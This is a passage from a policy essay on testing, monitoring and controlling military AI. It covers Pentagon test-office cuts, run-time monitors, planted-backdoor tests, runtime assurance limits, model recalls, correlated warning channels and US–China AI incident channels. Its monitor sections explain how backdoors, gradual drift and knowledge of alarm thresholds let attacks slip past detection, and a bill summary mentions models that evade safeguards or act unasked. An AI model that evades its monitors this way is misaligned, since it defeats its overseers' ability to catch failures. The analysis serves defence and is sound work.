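Congress created the operational test office in 1983 because weapons had failed in ways that better testing could have revealed. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August want him to reverse the cuts, and they mention the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a closer parallel to AI, since a computer misclassified friendly aircraft and three aircrew died. Testers had already found that fault, so the case also shows that testing can prevent such deaths only if the results reach the crew.

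Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon will gain very little from rushing a model into the field in 30 days if operators stop trusting a system whose failures nobody has mapped. They also point out that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects, which suggests that removing rules was not enough to produce working systems.

Field use is a poor way to find hidden vulnerabilities, which weakens the claim that it teaches more than tests. Troops learn about the failures that happen to them, but an opponent who has planted a backdoor or found a reliable way to deceive the system has good reason to save it for a crisis. Until then, the system will perform well. KataGo's weaknesses, for example, stayed hidden through years of ordinary play.

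### When speed is worth the risk

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose 100 enemy drones attack a base each month. The old defence stops 70 of them and a new AI system would stop 90. Six months of testing would then cost 6 × 20 = 120 extra hits. But the new system may have a flaw, and if the enemy exploits it for four months before engineers can repair it, the system will stop only 30 a month during that time, which costs 4 × 60 = 240 hits. If the chance of such a flaw is q, fielding the system at once is better when

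120 > 240q, or q < 0.5

This assumes that six months of testing would certainly find the flaw. If testers might miss it, the case for speed is even stronger. Hegseth's argument is therefore often convincing for a defensive system that the base can switch off and replace with the old one.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the drone that hunts launchers near nuclear forces. One failure there might provoke retaliation that no number of successful flights could make up for, and the Army can't undo a strike, though it can withdraw a faulty defence. The Department of Defense made much the same distinction in 2023 when it tied the required confidence in a system to the consequences of failure. A single 30-day rule for every frontier model doesn't account for this distinction, since the same model might edit a supply report in one office and draft a target list in another.

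### Making tests faster

Some of the time that programmes spend on testing is waste, and cutting it would satisfy both sides. The think tank CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) makes several proposals of this kind:

- Bring testers and operators in while developers are still designing the system, when a mistake costs much less to correct.
- Write contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't come across "hidden AI" late in the process.
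- Give all programmes the same validated simulation tools, including models of the enemy, so that each doesn't have to build its own.
- Revise the safety rules for test ranges, because a crash endangers fewer people when nobody is on board.

In the invented drone example, the reviewer wouldn't have had to argue about the 1,200 simulated flights if the company had used a shared simulator that the Pentagon had already validated. If the red team had joined before the company began its flights, the company would have flown them only once, with the repaired model. These measures don't shorten the search for new attacks, which depends on the skill of a few specialists.

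CNAS published its proposals two months before Hegseth cut the test office, and several depend on testers being available. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to put fast-track programmes explicitly under the office's oversight and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. Such a store would prevent another two-month gap.

### A Senate bill on commercial models

An assurance case for a commercial language model depends heavily on what its supplier discloses. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require more disclosure from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent reported. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their models' parameters, what security incidents they suspect, and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without being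 asked.

They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. The seven days begin only when the company decides that the problem is material, so it could delay the report by putting off that decision.

Of the bill's two sponsors, Banks wants to stop insiders and foreign governments from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand fears that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without sensible safeguards. The bill would help a reviewer most in checking whether somebody had tampered with a model. It would not replace tests of the finished tool, and a small company that sells the Army a recognition model for $5 million would probably be exempt.

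Congress may also write rules for autonomous weapons into law, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. A Senate panel has approved such rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. LawAI notes that drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

### Allies and rivals

The United States shares some of this work with its allies. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E agreed to host a British liaison officer and planned to coordinate its strategy with the United Kingdom's programme for reforming military testing. An early aim was to improve methods for validating AI-enabled systems. A wider test partnership had 33 active agreements with eight countries, six of them NATO members, on subjects such as electronic warfare and the use of one another's test ranges. These agreements can save money and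 spread good methods, but they don't commit the countries to a common standard for approving AI, so a British general who receives an American recognition model would still need to see the evidence for it.

The White House memorandum claims that competitors deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight, but it names no country and gives no evidence. If China fields systems with less testing, it may get them sooner, but its forces will also have more undiscovered weaknesses. American officials can't tell from the claim alone which of these effects would matter more in a war.

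## Catching manipulation in service and keeping it out of a crisis

Every system that officials approve will still have some weaknesses, however carefully they weigh the evidence. Operators have to notice when a fielded system goes wrong and limit the harm it can do, and anyone who receives a warning from it needs another way to check that warning. If a false output still leads to a threatening move, the government that made it has to explain it to the other government before that government responds.

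### What a run-time monitor compares

A run-time monitor is software that checks a model in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It usually has no correct answers to check against, because if they were available the model wouldn't be needed, so it relies on indirect signs. It might check whether new pictures resemble the training pictures, whether the model's answers resemble its usual ones, or whether they agree with readings from a different sensor.

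Suppose the launcher-recognition model normally marks 100 vehicles a day in one region. If vehicles come and go independently, the count will typically vary by about 10 (√100), so engineers might set the alarm to go off when it falls to 70. An attack that makes the model miss half of all vehicles lowers the count to about 50 and triggers the alarm on the first day. A backdoor that hides three launchers lowers it to about 97, which is within the normal daily variation.

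Slow changes are also hard to catch. The National Academies committee notes that even an update to a sensor's software can gradually shift the data a model receives. Engineers often compare each week with the one before so that seasonal changes don't set off alarms. But if an enemy adds camouflage little by little and the number of vehicles the model detects falls by 2% a week, no single week looks unusual. After a year the model detects only about 35% as many vehicles as at the start (0.98^52). Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would expose this decline, but it would also cause alarms whenever real traffic fell. An army could check whether the model was missing vehicles by driving a few of its own through the area.

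Some monitors send answers to a person when the model's stated confidence is low, but an attack can cause errors while leaving that confidence high. Such a monitor would have raised few alarms about the network that misread digits altered by an attack, or about KataGo in the games it was about to lose.

### Testing the monitor with a planted backdoor

To check a monitor with a simulated backdoor, as the committee recommends, testers could proceed roughly like this:

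1. Testers train a copy of the model to misbehave when it sees a harmless trigger, and install the copy on isolated equipment.
2. They run it for a while without the trigger to count false alarms.
3. They show the trigger at times the operators don't know, and vary how many answers it corrupts.
4. They record how many wrong answers get through before the alarm, and whether anyone responds to it.

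A commander can learn from the third step how large an attack has to be before the monitor is useful, but not how the monitor would handle a kind of backdoor the testers didn't think of.

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of attacks, gives a false alarm on 1% of other flights, and an enemy attacks one flight in 1,000. In 10,000 flights it will give about nine correct alarms and 100 false ones. Operators may stop paying attention, as they did in GAO's example of the intrusion light that was always red.

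### Limits on what a system may do alone

A limit on a system's actions works even when no monitor has detected a problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists runtime assurance as a method. In the usual design, a small program checks what the model is about to do, and a basic backup controller takes over if the action would break a rule. Engineers can verify the small program thoroughly even if they can't verify the model. The guidebook also recommends isolating critical code from the rest, which makes it harder for a fault in the model to disable the checker.

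For example, suppose a drone that must not cross a border flies at 30 metres per second and needs 150 metres to turn. The checker reads its position every half second, and the backup controller needs one second to take over, so the drone may travel 45 metres before it starts to turn. The checker must therefore act when the drone is at least 195 metres from the border. This guarantee fails if an enemy falsifies the position, so the checker needs a source of position data that the model doesn't use.

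Limits on each drone may not be enough if an enemy compromises all of them. If each of 50 drones may attack twice before a person renews its permission, an enemy who triggers the same backdoor in every drone can cause 100 mistaken attacks in a morning. A limit for the whole fleet, such as a pause after three attacks, would prevent most of these. But jammed drones can't keep a shared count, so each would need a strict limit, perhaps zero. The enemy could also use decoys to use up the fleet's three attacks, then move its launchers during the pause.

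### Going back to manual control

Switching off a suspect system is only safe if people can do its work. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000. Without Maven, those 20 could do perhaps 1% of the work. An army that no longer has the other posts can't return to its old way of fighting, so its commanders would have to choose very few targets or wait.

Militaries can prepare for a shutdown by deciding in advance which tasks come first and by making staff practise without the software. They can also plan to switch off one function at a time, because an enemy who knows that every alarm shuts everything down might find it easier to cause alarms than to deceive the model. If the language model that drafts summaries looks compromised, analysts may still be able to use the map and read the original reports.

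### Recalling a compromised model

When analysts find a backdoor in one drone, every drone running the same AI model is suspect. To withdraw the model, an armed force needs an up-to-date list of which version runs on which machine, including versions that other programmes have adapted from it. It also needs a replacement. The previous version is the obvious choice, but it has the same backdoor if its training data already included the poisoned pictures.

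Drones that are out of contact won't receive a recall order. Engineers could make the model run only if the drone has received a signed renewal within the past seven days, so that withholding renewals would disable a compromised model across the whole fleet within a week. But an enemy who blocked renewals for a week would ground every drone. A short renewal period is sensible in peacetime, and a commander might extend it when a war begins. Recalls and renewals should need signatures from at least two people, because anyone who could issue a recall alone could disable the fleet.

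Replacing a commercial language model may be slow. The Pentagon was still preparing to move its remaining classified work off Anthropic's models months after Maven had switched. Replacement might go faster in an emergency, but an office that depends on one model should know which other model it could switch to within a day.

### When two warnings are really one

In the Cold War false alarms, officers found the error by checking a second source. Suppose a warning system has two channels, a satellite that looks for missile exhaust and a radar that tracks objects in flight, and each gives a false alarm on 1% of days. (The rate is invented and far too high for a real system.) If the channels are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 27 years (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of days).

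If one AI model processes the data from both channels, both are wrong whenever the model is wrong, and the figure returns to 1%, or once every 100 days. An attacker who controls the model can produce a "confirmed" warning on any day they choose, so even 1% understates the risk.

Most real systems lie somewhere in between. Let p be each channel's false-alarm rate and β the share of its false alarms that have a cause in common with the other channel. The chance that both are wrong on the same day is then approximately

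βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that both are wrong on a given day | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | Once in 27 years |
| 1% | 0.02% | Once in 14 years |
| 10% | 0.11% | Once in 2.5 years |
| 100% | 1% | Once in 100 days |

Even a 10% overlap makes a double false alarm 11 times as frequent. Testers could easily miss an overlap that small, because they would see only a handful of double false alarms in years of operation.

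Leaders who wrongly assume that warning channels are independent will also misjudge a warning. Suppose each channel detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time, so an alarm is 95 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. If the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000 before any alarm, one alarm raises them to 95 to 1,000, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent alarm raises the probability to about 90%. If the second alarm only repeats the first, the probability is still about 9%, but leaders may think it is 90%.

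Requiring both channels to agree makes the system miss more real attacks. If each channel detects 95% of attacks, both will detect only about 90%, and an enemy who wants to hide an attack has to defeat just one of them. A third independent channel helps with both problems. If an alarm requires any two of the three to agree, false alarms occur on about 0.03% of days and the system misses only 0.7% of attacks.

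### A rule for choosing the second source

A channel that confirms a warning should therefore share no data, model or supplier with the channel that raised it:

- Someone who alters a shared data feed can deceive both channels, however different their models are.
- Two copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and some attacks also transfer to models that developers trained separately.
- A dishonest supplier, or an intruder in its network, could plant backdoors in both products.

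Complete separation is expensive, and a government may have few suppliers to choose from. Testers can at least check how much separation it has achieved by falsifying everything one channel depends on and seeing whether the other still gives the right reading.

The rule applies to written intelligence too. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the false report about a Chinese ship came from a single analyst at US Special Operations Command, and Lillis and Cohen describe how it circulated across the US military. Wide circulation can make one report look like several. If three headquarters warn about the same ship but all rely on the same analyst, their warnings count as one.

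### Attack or fault?

A full investigation can take weeks, but some checks are quick if the right records exist. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Time | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the model file's hash with the approved one | Seconds | A mismatch means that someone replaced the file or it has become damaged |
| Ask whether other units failed at the same time | Minutes | One failure suggests a local fault. Many suggest a shared flaw, bad shared data or a coordinated attack |
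| Replay the recorded input on a clean copy of the model | Minutes | If the copy is right, suspect the equipment or the file. If it is wrong too, suspect the input or the training |
| Compare the input with another sensor's record | Minutes | A difference suggests a broken sensor or altered data |
| Cover parts of the picture one at a time and rerun the model | Minutes to hours | If covering one marking corrects the answer, it may be an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger |
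| Search the network for intruders | Days or weeks | An intruder may be responsible, or may only have been spying |

These checks need a log of the raw input, the exact model version, the answer and its confidence, every login and change of settings, and what the operator did. The log should go to separate storage that the monitored system can't edit. The clocks on different machines must agree, or investigators can't tell which event came first. The autonomous systems guidebook has a section on cognitive instrumentation, which means recording what a system perceives and decides as well as what it does.

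One drone can store its video on a memory card, since compressed video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 2.25 gigabytes an hour. Transmitting the video is harder, especially under jamming, and an enemy may capture the drone with its log. The drone could transmit short clips of each detection and store the rest encrypted.

Officers don't need to know in the first few minutes whether a hacker or a dirty lens caused a suspect output. If it fails any quick check, they have enough reason not to act on it alone. Leaders in 1979 had about six minutes, which is enough time for most of the checks at the top of the table but not for finding out who was responsible. The cause matters later, when commanders decide whether to recall the model and what to tell the other side.

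Explaining the failure to another government may be the hardest part. Fujimoto and Benz cite an expert, Meserole, who warns that if a state's military AI causes an accident and others interpret it as aggression, de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult. Governments normally clear up a misunderstanding by presenting evidence, but engineers often can't explain convincingly why a model failed or promise that it won't fail again. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that states should agree on how to communicate about such failures before they deploy autonomous weapons. They are right, but several armed forces have already deployed such weapons without first reaching an agreement.

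### Human control of nuclear decisions

In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that AI should never decide to launch nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces it to five years of unofficial talks between Brookings, a US think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 similarly makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision sets no technical test.

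Trump and Xi extended the idea to conventional forces when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first describes an agreement that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made with AI, and then one that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower. It would allow a drone to destroy a single truck without human involvement, and if the truck turned out to be a nuclear launcher, the opponent would be unlikely to consider the strike minor. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

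Human involvement did not prevent the false report about the Chinese ship, because people wrote it, read it and planned the boarding. An article in War on the Rocks argues for going beyond promises of human oversight and setting a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch, modelled on the safety rules for civil nuclear power. To meet that limit, governments would have to examine the whole system, including the parts that inform the launch decision.

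It would also be very hard to show that a country meets the limit. By the 3/n rule, about 80 years without an accidental launch puts an upper bound of roughly 4% on the yearly probability of one, which is far too high to be reassuring. Engineers would have to calculate the probability from estimates for each component, and wrongly assuming independence could put the result off by a factor of 100, as in the two-channel example.

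### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. Within a week the two governments had agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" and a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet again in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents".

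Public statements leave out most of what the channel would need to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents count, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's "SI models". That term might not cover a small vision model on a drone, although its mistakes could be just as dangerous in a crisis.

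The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. Before that, according to Lawfare, the Soviet ambassador sent messages home by handing them to a telegraph runner and hoping he wouldn't stop on the way. Leaders later used the hotline in crises such as the Six-Day War, but it didn't prevent the quarrel over the 1979 false alarm. In an article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing still lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

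A simple rule would be for each side to notify the other whenever it suspects that an AI failure has caused its forces to move or fire. The message could include the time and place, confirmation that commanders have switched the system off, and what the forces will do next. The last part matters most because the other side can check it. If one side promises that its aircraft will return to base within 20 minutes, the other can see on radar whether they do. The channel also needs strong authentication, or a third party could send a false apology or warning.

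Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, leaders will have "a channel rather than a process". Earlier talks had a related problem. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, says Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new dialogue, which leaves Washington to shape most of it.

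### Shared test standards

Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing these models. Nothing public suggests that these plans include military systems.

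The United States and China would both be safer if each tested whether its warning system still works when someone falsifies one channel, and they could agree on how to run that test without exchanging results. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but expects distrust to get in the way. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists proposals that go further, calling for red lines around nuclear systems and human control over consequential cyberattacks.

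### Promises that nobody can check

Fujimoto and Benz support arms control, but they take seriously critics' objection that agreements on military AI are worthless because nobody can verify them. They describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Software has no such signature, and an engineer could remove a human operator's role with an update the day after an inspector saw that person at the controls. The ban on biological weapons has gone without a formal verification system for decades, partly because private companies do much of the research and most of it also has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder still to verify.

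Some useful measures don't depend on verification. Cold War governments used confidence-building measures, such as incident notices, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. A country that keeps independent sensors is also better protected against false warnings, even if its rival cheats on a promise to do the same.

The reply is weaker for nuclear launch, where governments are under the most pressure to break a promise of human control. A government that fears a first strike has a strong reason to build something like the Soviet Perimeter system, and could do so secretly. Fujimoto and Benz point out that each side still benefits if its rival keeps people in charge, since full automation on either side endangers both. That gives governments a reason to make the promise and help each other keep it, but it doesn't let anyone detect a violation.

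Critics also object that disclosing weaknesses helps attackers, and some disclosures do. An enemy who knows that a monitor raises an alarm at 70 vehicles a day can hide only 20 to avoid triggering it. But an enemy gains little from learning that a country compares two independent sensors before it acts, because deceiving both is still hard. Governments can therefore share procedures while keeping thresholds, test results and known flaws secret.

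Recalls are the difficult case because a country that announces it has withdrawn a model from its warning system may reassure a rival who noticed something odd, but also reveals a gap that the rival could exploit. The country would usually be wise to say nothing until a replacement is running. But if the faulty model has already caused forces to move, waiting is probably riskier than announcing the recall.
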